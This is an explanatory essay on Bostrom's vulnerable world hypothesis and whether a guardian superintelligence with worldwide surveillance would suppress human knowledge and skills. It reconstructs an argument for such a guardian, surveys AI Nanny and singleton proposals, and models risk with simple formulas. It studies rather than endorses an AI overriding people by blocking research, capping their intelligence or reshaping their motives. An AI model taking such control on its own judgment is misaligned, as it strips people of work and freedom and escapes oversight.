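# Would a guardian AI suppress human capability to prevent catastrophe? The argument from the vulnerable world hypothesis

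## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and what would a guardian AI be?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that if people keep developing technology, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization very likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and coordinating states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) that has worldwide power and is charged with protecting humanity from catastrophe. The question is whether a guardian AI that accepted the hypothesis would decide that people should know less and be able to do less. The answer depends largely on the exact content of the hypothesis and on what "able to do less" means.

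### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one, which he attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful about what they draw. European ships and weapons were arguably a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. People also cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

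Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. That difficulty, with some help from treaties, has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

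If Szilard asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but explaining why would spread the secret. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, as he did in reality with Einstein's help, and the government shuts every university physics department. Some of the expelled students and professors will guess what the danger is, and scientists abroad will find the method on their own. The government could instead restrict the ingredients, but metal is everywhere, and shards of glass would remain across the landscape long after the police had confiscated every window.

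In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance. Anyone caught with forbidden materials could be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down, and the destruction stops only when nobody is left who can assemble a bomb from the ruins. Survivors would still pass down the secret, so the danger would return once people started making glass again. Both versions leave people able to do far less than before, either because a government takes away the means or because war destroys them.

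Bostrom concedes that the urn is a crude model and suggests imagining balls with textures that give some clue to their color, and strings that tie certain balls together. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to the paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further. He argues that engineers build new technologies step by step out of older ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's argument, not a refutation. A guardian that can't tell which technologies are dangerous has a reason to slow all of them, but with a good map it could forbid a few and permit the rest.

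### The exact claim

The intuitive version of the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The precise version is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

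1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to stop a destructive act before anyone carries it out. States today cannot do this reliably enough to make a serious crime by an individual or small group virtually impossible, even a crime that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
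3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act to a large degree out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few are the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting more than a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. Both world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and had mostly recovered within a few years.

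These events are terrible but fall well short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold deliberately, because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The vulnerable world hypothesis gives no date and names no technology, so the danger could lie in biology, weapons or somewhere else, and it could be ten years away or three hundred. The hypothesis could be true and civilization could still survive, because the hypothesis applies only to a world that keeps developing technology and does not leave the semi-anarchic default condition in time. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as well as machines, so a guardian that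 restricted technology in this sense would have to restrict thought.

### Four types of vulnerability

A technology could devastate civilization in different ways, and the remedy depends on which. Bostrom distinguishes four types.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set it off | A physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet |
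| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to hit back |
| 2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |

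Physicists put the chance of the accident in the Type 0 example at practically nothing, but experts do miscalculate. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing.

Type 1 matters most for the question of human capability, because its danger comes from the number of people able to cause mass destruction. In Type 2a the dangerous actors are a handful of states, and changing what ordinary people know or own would do little to stop them. In Type 2b governments can usually act after the fact. Emissions, for example, take years to build up, officials can penalize polluters later, and it does no great harm if a few escape. In Type 1 governments would have to act beforehand, because even a few people could do great harm. Bostrom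 thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction despite any threat of punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. With easy nukes, a few hundred of them acting separately could destroy a few hundred cities.

Whether a destructive technology is easy enough to use to make the world vulnerable depends on how much damage a single success would do. Bostrom imagines a technology that takes five semi-skilled people a year to put to use. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the result is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single point of release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. A Type 1 vulnerability therefore depends on how many people are both willing and able to cause devastation, weighted by the harm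 each could do. Society can reduce that number by changing what people want or what they are able to do, or it can leave both alone and catch people in the attempt.

### Routes to stabilization

To stabilize the world, in Bostrom's sense, is to leave the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that keeps a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. He lists four theoretical possibilities:

1. Restrict technological development.
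2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the wide range of motives that humans have.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He expects little from the first two. He considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and ruinous, though he favors holding back some especially dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives would not be enough against some Type 1 technologies, because they would need only one willing user anywhere on Earth, so shrinking the residual would not help unless it reached zero. Ćirković is more hopeful about changing motives. He argues that membership in the residual is not fixed and that policy can influence who ends up in it.

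That leaves policing and governance. Policing is the main tool against Type 1, and Bostrom illustrates an extreme form of it with a scheme in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound for computers to analyze. Type 2a calls for governance, since a state with perfect control of its own citizens could still strike first. Some dangers require both. If one malicious release of a virus could kill billions, a single country that declined to police its laboratories would put every other country at risk.

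Bostrom argues that with both in place, most vulnerabilities would be under control and scientific and technological development could safely continue, even in a vulnerable world. The paper is best known for its surveillance scheme, so readers can easily miss that the scheme is meant to let this development continue.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He claims to have found a reason in their favor, but says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He writes very little about the dangers of such systems, and warns readers not to conclude that he thinks the dangers are small. Arguing from the hypothesis to a policy, whether world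 government or a guardian AI, therefore requires premises that Bostrom did not supply.

### From governments to a guardian

In the 2019 paper, states and international institutions stabilize the world, with software as an aid. Other writers have proposed giving the job to an AI. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. People would build it to delay the Singularity (the creation of dramatically superhuman AI) until they understood the Singularity better, or to prevent it forever. In a popular essay on the same idea, Goertzel doubted that people could enforce a selective ban on dangerous technologies without a system like this.

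In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin objects that Goertzel's machine is itself superintelligent and hard to control. As a stopgap, he looks for the simplest AI that could do the job, which he takes to be a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI. Phil Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, comes closest to a guardian AI meant for a Type 1 problem. Torres argues that new technologies are giving nonstate actors unprecedented offensive power, and that the same trend is weakening states' ability to enforce the law, so more state surveillance won't solve the problem. The only plausible escape Torres sees is a "supersingleton" under a friendly superintelligence.

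Bostrom also introduced the term singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A guardian AI would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, so the term doesn't specify how much the agency interferes. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that would only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would hardly notice in daily life. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that such a machine would micromanage the way large human bureaucracies do.

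Fictional guardians vary just as widely. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, a "Protector God" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In another, a "Gatekeeper" aims only to prevent a second superintelligence with as little interference as necessary, but technological progress is still "forever stymied" because so many lines of research lead to superintelligence. In a short scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by contrast, people keep democratic access to advanced AI while a superhuman AI monitors the whole world to stop anyone from developing misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend).

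### Suppression and interdiction

Human capability means the knowledge, skills, tools and materials that are spread across many people and let them act without the guardian. So a population that got its food, medicine and electricity from the guardian's machines could be very rich but have little human capability.

Capability suppression is the deliberate lowering or capping of that capability. A guardian that left every existing skill alone but blocked all new ones would be suppressing capability. If people let their skills lapse because the guardian did everything better, the loss would not count as suppression, because nobody intended it. Interdiction means detecting and stopping a specific harmful act while leaving general capability in place. In the easy-nukes story, confiscating glass and batteries is suppression, while watching for the person who starts to put them together is interdiction.

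A guardian AI could prevent biologists from making a pandemic pathogen either by monitoring their work or by denying them the training and equipment. In the first case, a trained virologist works in a well-equipped laboratory, and the guardian monitors what she orders and what she does at the bench. It stops her only if she begins to assemble a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, so she loses her privacy but can still develop vaccines. In the second case, the guardian closes virology courses and keeps the equipment off the market, so another biologist never becomes a virologist and never makes a vaccine. He may keep his privacy, since nobody needs to watch him. If the guardian one day stopped working, the trained virologist would be able to make a vaccine or a pathogen, while the other biologist would lack the ability to make either.

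Proposals can combine suppression and interdiction. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that the machines are no longer sold to anyone who wants one. Researchers could still get DNA and do most of their current work, but they would not own the machines. This small amount of suppression is meant to make interdiction easier, because a few companies are far simpler to monitor than everyone who might own a machine.

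## How does the reasoning get from a vulnerable world to suppressing human capability?

To conclude from the vulnerable world hypothesis that it should make people less capable, a guardian AI would need further premises about its goal, how well it can catch dangerous people and how reliable it is. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as a reason for better policing and global governance, and expects science and technology to continue under both. Few authors defend the complete argument for suppression, and the version below is mostly a reconstruction. It takes some premises from published work and adds others that the conclusion requires.

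### The six premises

1. The vulnerable world hypothesis is probably true.
2. The guardian minimizes the probability of catastrophic harm to people and gives no separate weight to freedom or growth. A guardian with this goal is protection-maximizing.
3. Nothing can reduce the apocalyptic residual to zero, so a few people will always be willing to cause mass destruction.
4. Interdiction is less reliable or more costly than incapacity. It is harder to catch everyone who tries to make a weapon than to ensure that nobody has the knowledge or the means.
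5. The guardian can supply the benefits and defenses that human capability used to supply, such as medicine, food and protection from natural disasters.
6. Guardian failure is improbable enough to ignore. Guardian failure means that the guardian breaks down, pursues the wrong goal or makes a catastrophic error.

The conclusion is that the guardian should suppress human capability.

Suppose the guardian has to decide whether people may go on learning how to engineer viruses. It expects that someone will eventually find an easy way to make a virus that kills billions (premise 1), and that a few people would release it (premise 3). If the skills stay widespread, civilization survives only as long as the guardian catches every attempt. Keeping people from learning the skills is more reliable, because the guardian might miss an attempt but people without the skills can't make one (premise 4).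 Suppression would normally lead to deaths too, because the same skills produce vaccines, but the guardian can make the vaccines itself (premise 5). Depending on a single machine would normally be dangerous, but the guardian considers its own failure too unlikely to matter (premise 6). It gives no weight to virologists losing their profession or to everyone losing some independence (premise 2).

A simple sum shows where each premise enters. If the individual probabilities are small, the total probability of catastrophe is roughly

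M + H + (F × D)

M is the probability that people cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, and the guardian does not stop them. H is the probability that a natural hazard, such as an asteroid or a new disease, causes one. F is the probability that the guardian fails, and D is the probability that such a failure ends in catastrophe. D is lower if people have the skills to cope without the guardian.

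Compared with interdiction, suppression should reduce M, but it may raise H and D. It lowers the total only if M falls by more than the combined rise in H and F × D. Premises 3 and 4 imply that M falls, premise 5 that H stays the same, and premise 6 that F is so small that D hardly matters.

### What happens without each premise

The pressure to suppress human capability comes mostly from the guardian's goal, and less from the vulnerable world hypothesis. Even in a world that is not vulnerable, where M may be tiny, a guardian that cares only about the total would suppress human capability to make M smaller, whatever people lost. A guardian that also values freedom or growth could accept the other five premises and still leave people their skills. The hypothesis matters much more to this second guardian, because it has to know how large the danger is before it can decide how much to give up.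 The hypothesis also matters to people who are deciding whether to build a guardian at all.

If the apocalyptic residual could reach zero, the guardian would no longer have to worry about Type 1 vulnerabilities, but accidents could still cause devastation. Bostrom calls these Type 0 vulnerabilities and describes them as the limiting case of Type 1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors. The guardian would still have grounds to restrict risky experiments, but much weaker grounds to keep ordinary people from studying microbiology.

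Bostrom doubts that anything short of "radically re-engineering human nature on a fully global scale" would shrink the residual enough. No government could do that, but a superintelligence might. A guardian able to replace the world's doctors and engineers might also be able to change what people want, and it could then leave their skills alone. Changing what people want would be neither capability suppression nor interdiction as defined so far, though many people would dread it more than either.

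The choice between suppression and interdiction depends on premise 4. If the guardian can catch every attempt without using too many resources, M is the same under both policies and suppression gains nothing. A protection-maximizing guardian would care about the resources used to watch everyone only because it could have used them to reduce some other risk. According to Bostrom, interception depends on how long it takes to put the technology to use, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. Someone who assembles an easy nuke from glass, metal and a battery may need only a few minutes and may look like someone fixing a lamp, whereas someone who needs months in a specialized laboratory is much easier to catch.

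Bostrom's discussion of false alarms suggests why a guardian might prefer to make people incapable of mass destruction. As an extreme measure, he mentions jailing anyone whom unreliable indicators give a more than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been ruined. A milder version would only bar suspects from the necessary equipment and materials. A guardian that could not tell plotters from innocent people at all could extend that ban to everyone, which would suppress human capability but remove the need to work out who was dangerous.

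Premise 5 is needed because people use their capability to protect themselves as well as to threaten each other. Bostrom points out that a civilization can remove some natural dangers, such as meteor strikes, only once its technology is good enough. He also describes a "bleeding world", in which delay does continuous damage because people are dying of old age or suffering in ways that better technology would prevent. If the guardian could not provide this protection itself, suppression would leave people exposed to meteors and disease. If it could provide only some of it, the argument would support suppression only in the fields where it could take over. For example, it might have good reason to close biology laboratories but not to stop people from farming.

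Without premise 6, the guardian has to consider what would happen to people after it failed. Their ability to survive and rebuild depends on the same knowledge and tools that suppression removes. A guardian that expected to fail one day would have a reason to keep people capable even if it cared only about their safety.

### Why Bostrom does not draw this conclusion

Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "technological relinquishment". Since he counts ideas and institutions as technology, a complete halt would require people everywhere to more or less stop inventing things, which he calls "hardly realistic". He adds that such a halt, if achieved, would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". By existential catastrophe he means either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its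 potential to realize value, so people could suffer one even while living safely and comfortably for a million years.

The objection that a halt is unrealistic depends largely on the weakness of human institutions. Bostrom gives several examples. US agencies failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The debate over whether to publish certain avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Even if a few journals rejected dangerous papers, an author could go to another journal or post the work on a personal web page. States also compete, so a country that gives up a technology gives an advantage to rivals that don't.

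A guardian AI with worldwide power would face few of these obstacles. It would not need the cooperation of editors or governments, it could read a manuscript before anyone circulated it, and it could apply the same rule in every country. Some obstacles would remain, because people already know a great deal and many dangerous materials are widespread. Bostrom notes that the world could stay vulnerable even after people had lost the ability to make nuclear weapons, if enough weapons remained. But a guardian AI would remove much of the reason for thinking that a halt is unrealistic.

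The objection about stagnation would still apply, but only to a guardian whose goal counts lost potential. A guardian told to prevent existential catastrophes in Bostrom's full sense would have to treat permanent stagnation as a failure, while one told only to minimize the chance of mass death would not count stagnation against suppression.

In an intermediate case, the guardian's task is to prevent devastation as the vulnerable world hypothesis defines it. That definition includes a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, so a guardian that took away electricity would probably cause the devastation it was supposed to prevent. The guardian could still freeze human capability at today's level, or reduce it if the guardian's own machines kept up production.

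The stagnation objection also assumes that invention stops when people stop inventing. Under premise 5, the guardian could continue the research itself and distribute the results. People's lives might keep improving even as they understood less and less about how anything worked. Whether that would waste humanity's potential depends on whether people have to realize it themselves, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

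Bostrom also has a reason to doubt premise 4. His paper compares several countermeasures, including keeping dangerous information secret and restricting access to materials and instruments. Both are forms of capability suppression, and he finds both limited. Secrecy is at best a "stopgap measure" because other people can rediscover the idea. Restricting access works well against some threats, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or when too much of the economy needs them. He considers surveillance combined with interdiction a more general solution for dangerous acts by individuals. He says the hypothesis supports having the ability to stop activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and almost nobody disapproves of studying chemistry.

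In some fields, though, Bostrom favors something close to suppression. He would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, because a cheaper or smaller enrichment plant would make it easier to build a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. Ideally, he writes, the world would have "technological regress" in this area. He also questions whether amateur genetic engineering is worth the risk of spreading dangerous abilities to people who are not accountable to anyone.

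His account of how vulnerabilities end supports the same conclusion. A period of vulnerability ends either when an affordable defense appears or when people lose the ability to cause the harm. A guardian that expected no defense against some weapon would therefore have to either watch everyone forever or make people less capable.

### Who has come near the conclusion

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues from five premises of his own:

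1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology, even if one wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, people will increasingly lack the ability to monitor it and to prevent dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that could be relied on to launch a full-scale positive Singularity.
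5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel describes his fifth premise as a value judgment and the others as factual claims that are likely but not certain. He concludes that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea. His claims about easier destruction and failing oversight describe much the same danger as a Type 1 vulnerability. However, he wants the nanny to allow time for research into how to create a good Singularity, and none of his premises implies that people should know less in the meantime.

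One of the nanny's built-in goals comes closer to suppression, because Goertzel requires it to stop anyone from developing technology that could interfere with its other goals. Those include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so the mandate could cover far more than weapons. Strong encryption could count as a threat because it might hide people from the nanny's surveillance, and privately owned robot factories could count as one because they might help people resist it. However, Goertzel also wants the nanny to have a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose. He compares its supervision of inventors to a friendly, highly intelligent person overseeing the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

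The nanny also undermines one of Goertzel's premises for building it. He argues that nobody can halt technology, but a machine with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots presumably could. Once it was built, the main argument against permanent restraint would be his judgment that such restraint is undesirable. The design reflects that judgment by requiring the nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But Goertzel suggests that if people still had no safe way to launch a Singularity by then, they could restart the nanny for another couple of hundred years.

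The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, it will most likely be because people or human-level AI gave up trying to create one. Goertzel's later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents the nanny as one plausible way this could happen. LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* also allows for a delay that lasts until certain conditions are met. Even a permanent delay would block superhuman AI without necessarily taking away anything people can do now.

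Goertzel calls his own proposal "odious" and says it irritates him, but he thinks the same of government and considers both necessary. He is also candid about the risk of a mistake, replying only "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

A little-read proposal posted online in 2024 comes closer to the full argument. It combines the vulnerable world hypothesis with a strict precautionary principle. Under this principle, humanity must eliminate every existential risk in advance, whatever it has to give up, because it can't learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error. According to the proposal, people can't do this themselves because they can't predict every threat, develop every defense in time or watch the whole world at once. It concludes that they should give the task to an aligned superintelligence (one that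 reliably acts on human intentions and values), which it calls a guardian AI.

To do the job reliably, the guardian would have to remain far more powerful than anything else. The proposal therefore calls for an "intelligence restriction", a permanent upper limit on the intelligence of every other AI system and every living being, including humans. In the proposal, this limit is expected to be astronomically high, so it would not leave anyone ignorant or disadvantaged.

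A permanent cap on human intelligence is capability suppression as defined here, even if nobody ever reaches the cap. But its purpose is to prevent rivals from overpowering the guardian. People far below the cap could still know how to make a pandemic virus, so the guardian would have to deal with a Type 1 vulnerability by other means, such as the constant monitoring the proposal also includes. To remove that danger by limiting intelligence, the guardian would have to set the cap low enough for people to notice. The proposal's requirement to eliminate risk regardless of the sacrifice could lead the guardian to do this, since it sets no obvious point at which to stop.

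### The nanny among other proposals for controlling AI

Most writers who discuss a single controlling AI want it to stop other AIs. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sort worldwide solutions into four groups: no advanced AI, one dominant AI, a network of AIs that police each other, and humans who merge with AI or work inside it. They put the AI Nanny in the second group and describe four levels of it. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The next two are a large AI built by an international project and a police force of narrow AIs. The most advanced is Goertzel's nanny, which would be as far above humans as humans are above apes. They expect a nanny to preserve civilization in nearly its present form, with benefits such as cures for disease, but they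 rank this outcome below a future in which a superintelligence maximizes human values.

The options Turchin and his co-authors give for preventing advanced AI altogether look more like capability suppression. One is to restrict a scarce ingredient of AI, such as programmers, knowledge of how to create AI, chip factories, internet access or electricity. There were about 200 chip factories when they wrote, and closing them would stop the supply of new computers, though the existing ones might already be enough to build a dangerous AI. They note that such restrictions would need global coordination and would have significant economic consequences. Because people use electricity and the internet for nearly everything, a guardian that aimed only to prevent rival AIs could end up lowering human capability in general.

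They also report an objection from the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making a nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If that is right, people who could justify premise 6 would already know most of what they needed to build a superintelligence with better goals than protection alone, so they would have little reason to build a guardian that satisfied premise 2.

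Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, survey ways to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. They think a nanny is promising but are unsure whether it is feasible. Its goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other AGIs without harming human interests, and Sotala and Yampolskiy are not sure that such goals would be much easier to define than those of an AGI with more freedom to act. They also repeat Goertzel's own concerns that the nanny would have to come to power ethically and might behave unpredictably.

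Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also covers relinquishing AGI and international mass surveillance, but its only category devoted to human capabilities in general is about enhancing them, which they think could somewhat reduce the risk from AGI. Their advice differs from the six-premise argument because they are worried about powerful AI. If the danger comes from the apocalyptic residual, more capable people are a threat. But they may help defend against a powerful AI, and a guardian would be one.

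## How much risk would lower human capability remove?

Suppression is meant to lower M, the risk of a catastrophe caused by people. How far M falls depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe, how likely each is to do it, and how many would have to act before civilization fell. Nobody knows any of these numbers well, but simple formulas show how they interact.

### If one attacker is enough

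Suppose that N people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has an independent chance p of causing one in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, a million capable people produce a risk of about 63 percent a year. With 100,000 capable people the risk is about 10 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1 percent.

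The chance p depends on whether a person wants to cause a catastrophe, tries, succeeds and escapes the guardian's notice. Interdiction lowers p, while suppression lowers N, the number of capable people. When the total risk is small, it is approximately N × p, so stopping nine in ten attempts reduces it as much as making nine in ten capable people incapable.

When N × p is large, the first cuts in the number of capable people do little to lower the risk. Ten million capable people make a catastrophe almost certain within a year. If the guardian took the capability away from nine million of them, the yearly risk would still be 63 percent. With 1,000 capable people, the risk is only 0.1 percent a year, but it grows to nearly 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years, so a guardian that planned far enough ahead would consider even 1,000 too many.

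Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) extends this reasoning to the whole galaxy. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why astronomers see so little sign of alien civilizations if there is nothing special about Earth. Cooper argues that any species with the computers to build rockets will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In terms of the formula, N becomes so large that catastrophe is likely even if p is tiny. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the number of surviving civilizations would halve at regular intervals, leaving only about one in a thousand after ten intervals. But the lack of visible aliens is weak evidence for this, since astronomers would also see none if life were rare.

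Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one to five people engineer a virus and start an epidemic. Righetti starts with everyone who has enough money, grouped by education, then estimates how many of them could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those could also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid the police, how many would try in a given year, and how often a released virus would spread. By these estimates, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus today, and the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. If future AI could coach beginners through laboratory work and help them plan attacks, and nobody took countermeasures, the estimates would rise to 981,000 people and about 1 percent a year. The 1 percent figure is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 0.15 to 13 percent.

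In this comparison, N grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to attack. At baseline, Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt an attack each year, but only 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. A guardian that took skills away from the least dangerous 90 percent of capable people would therefore remove much less than 90 percent of the risk.

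These epidemics are also far smaller than the devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis. Righetti counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths and puts the upper end of the range at 10 million, which is less than 1 percent of the deaths needed to meet Bostrom's threshold. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) reviewed the model and estimated somewhat lower risks, with medians of 0.1 percent a year now and 0.6 percent with the AI help.

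### If it takes many attackers

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, civilization would fall only after hundreds of successful attacks. Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual in such a world would more plausibly reduce Type 1 risk by 5 or 10 percent than by anything close to half.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the black ball would be. If a new technology made it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he thinks it about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing all 8 billion people could therefore take anywhere from 8,000 attackers to one. He suggests giving roughly equal probability to each order of magnitude (factor of ten) in the number of attackers needed, which statisticians call a uniform prior in log space.

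Bostrom does not show a calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct one. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing and able to attack, and that the number needed to devastate civilization lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000. That range covers four orders of magnitude, so each has a probability of 25 percent. With 10,000 attackers, devastation is certain. If the guardian cuts them to 1,000, civilization survives in the cases where it would have taken more than 1,000, which have a probability of 25 percent. If the guardian only halves them to 5,000, civilization survives only in the cases where it would have taken more than 5,000. On a logarithmic scale the stretch from 5,000 to 10,000 is about 30 percent of one order of magnitude, or 7.5 percent of the whole range. In general, dividing the number of attackers by k removes this share of the risk:

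log10(k) / 4

The 4 is the number of orders of magnitude the uncertainty spans. If it spanned three, halving would remove 10 percent of the risk, and if it spanned six, halving would remove 5 percent. Bostrom's figures therefore fit an uncertainty of three to six orders of magnitude.

Bostrom is discussing ways to change what people want, but the same calculation applies to what they can do. The number of attackers is the number of capable people multiplied by the share who are willing. If the guardian halves the number of people who can engineer a virus, and the willing share stays the same, the number of attackers also halves, which removes the same 7.5 percent.

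| People who keep the capability | Attackers left | Risk removed | People who lose the capability, out of every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 7.5% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 25% | 9,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 75% | 9,990 |

By this calculation, a maximizer would favor extreme cuts. The first tenfold cut takes the capability from 9,000 of every 10,000 people, the second from 900 more, and the third from 90 more, yet each removes 25 percent of the original risk. Moderate suppression is a very bad option because it takes the capability from half the population and leaves more than 90 percent of the risk. Even a guardian that counted each person's loss as a harm would, on these numbers, choose either no suppression or nearly total suppression.

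There is also no natural place to stop. Once a single attacker might be enough, the risk depends on the chance that at least one exists, and the first formula applies again. Each further tenfold cut then removes about nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

The first formula gives a similar result if nobody knows p. Suppose a million people are capable, and p is equally likely to be one in a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand, a million or ten million. The average yearly risk is then about 75 percent. Halving the number of capable people lowers it to about 69 percent, and a tenfold cut to about 55 percent. In both models, the guardian's uncertainty makes small cuts look useless, so it would seem to need large ones.

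### Where the sum fails

The result depends heavily on the initial number of attackers. The example begins with 10,000, the largest number that devastation could require. If a million people were willing and able to attack, the guardian could cut their number a hundredfold, to 10,000, without reducing the risk. If there were only 100, the risk would start at 50 percent, and halving their number would lower it by 7.5 percentage points, a 15 percent reduction.

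The result also depends on the prior. If the guardian spread its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 10,000 rather than over the orders of magnitude, halving the attackers would halve the risk. If it thought there was a 50 percent chance that one attacker would be enough, even cutting the attackers a thousandfold would remove at most half the risk, because ten would remain.

Both formulas assume that people act independently, but attackers copy and recruit each other. Bostrom expects more people to consider destroying a city after someone has done it. Suppose that a million capable people are divided into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and that each group acts together or not at all. If each person's yearly chance of attacking is still one in a million, the chance of any attack falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but an attack would involve 1,000 people. This grouping makes civilization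 much safer if one attacker can destroy it, but the lower chance of attack is much less reassuring if destroying it takes hundreds.

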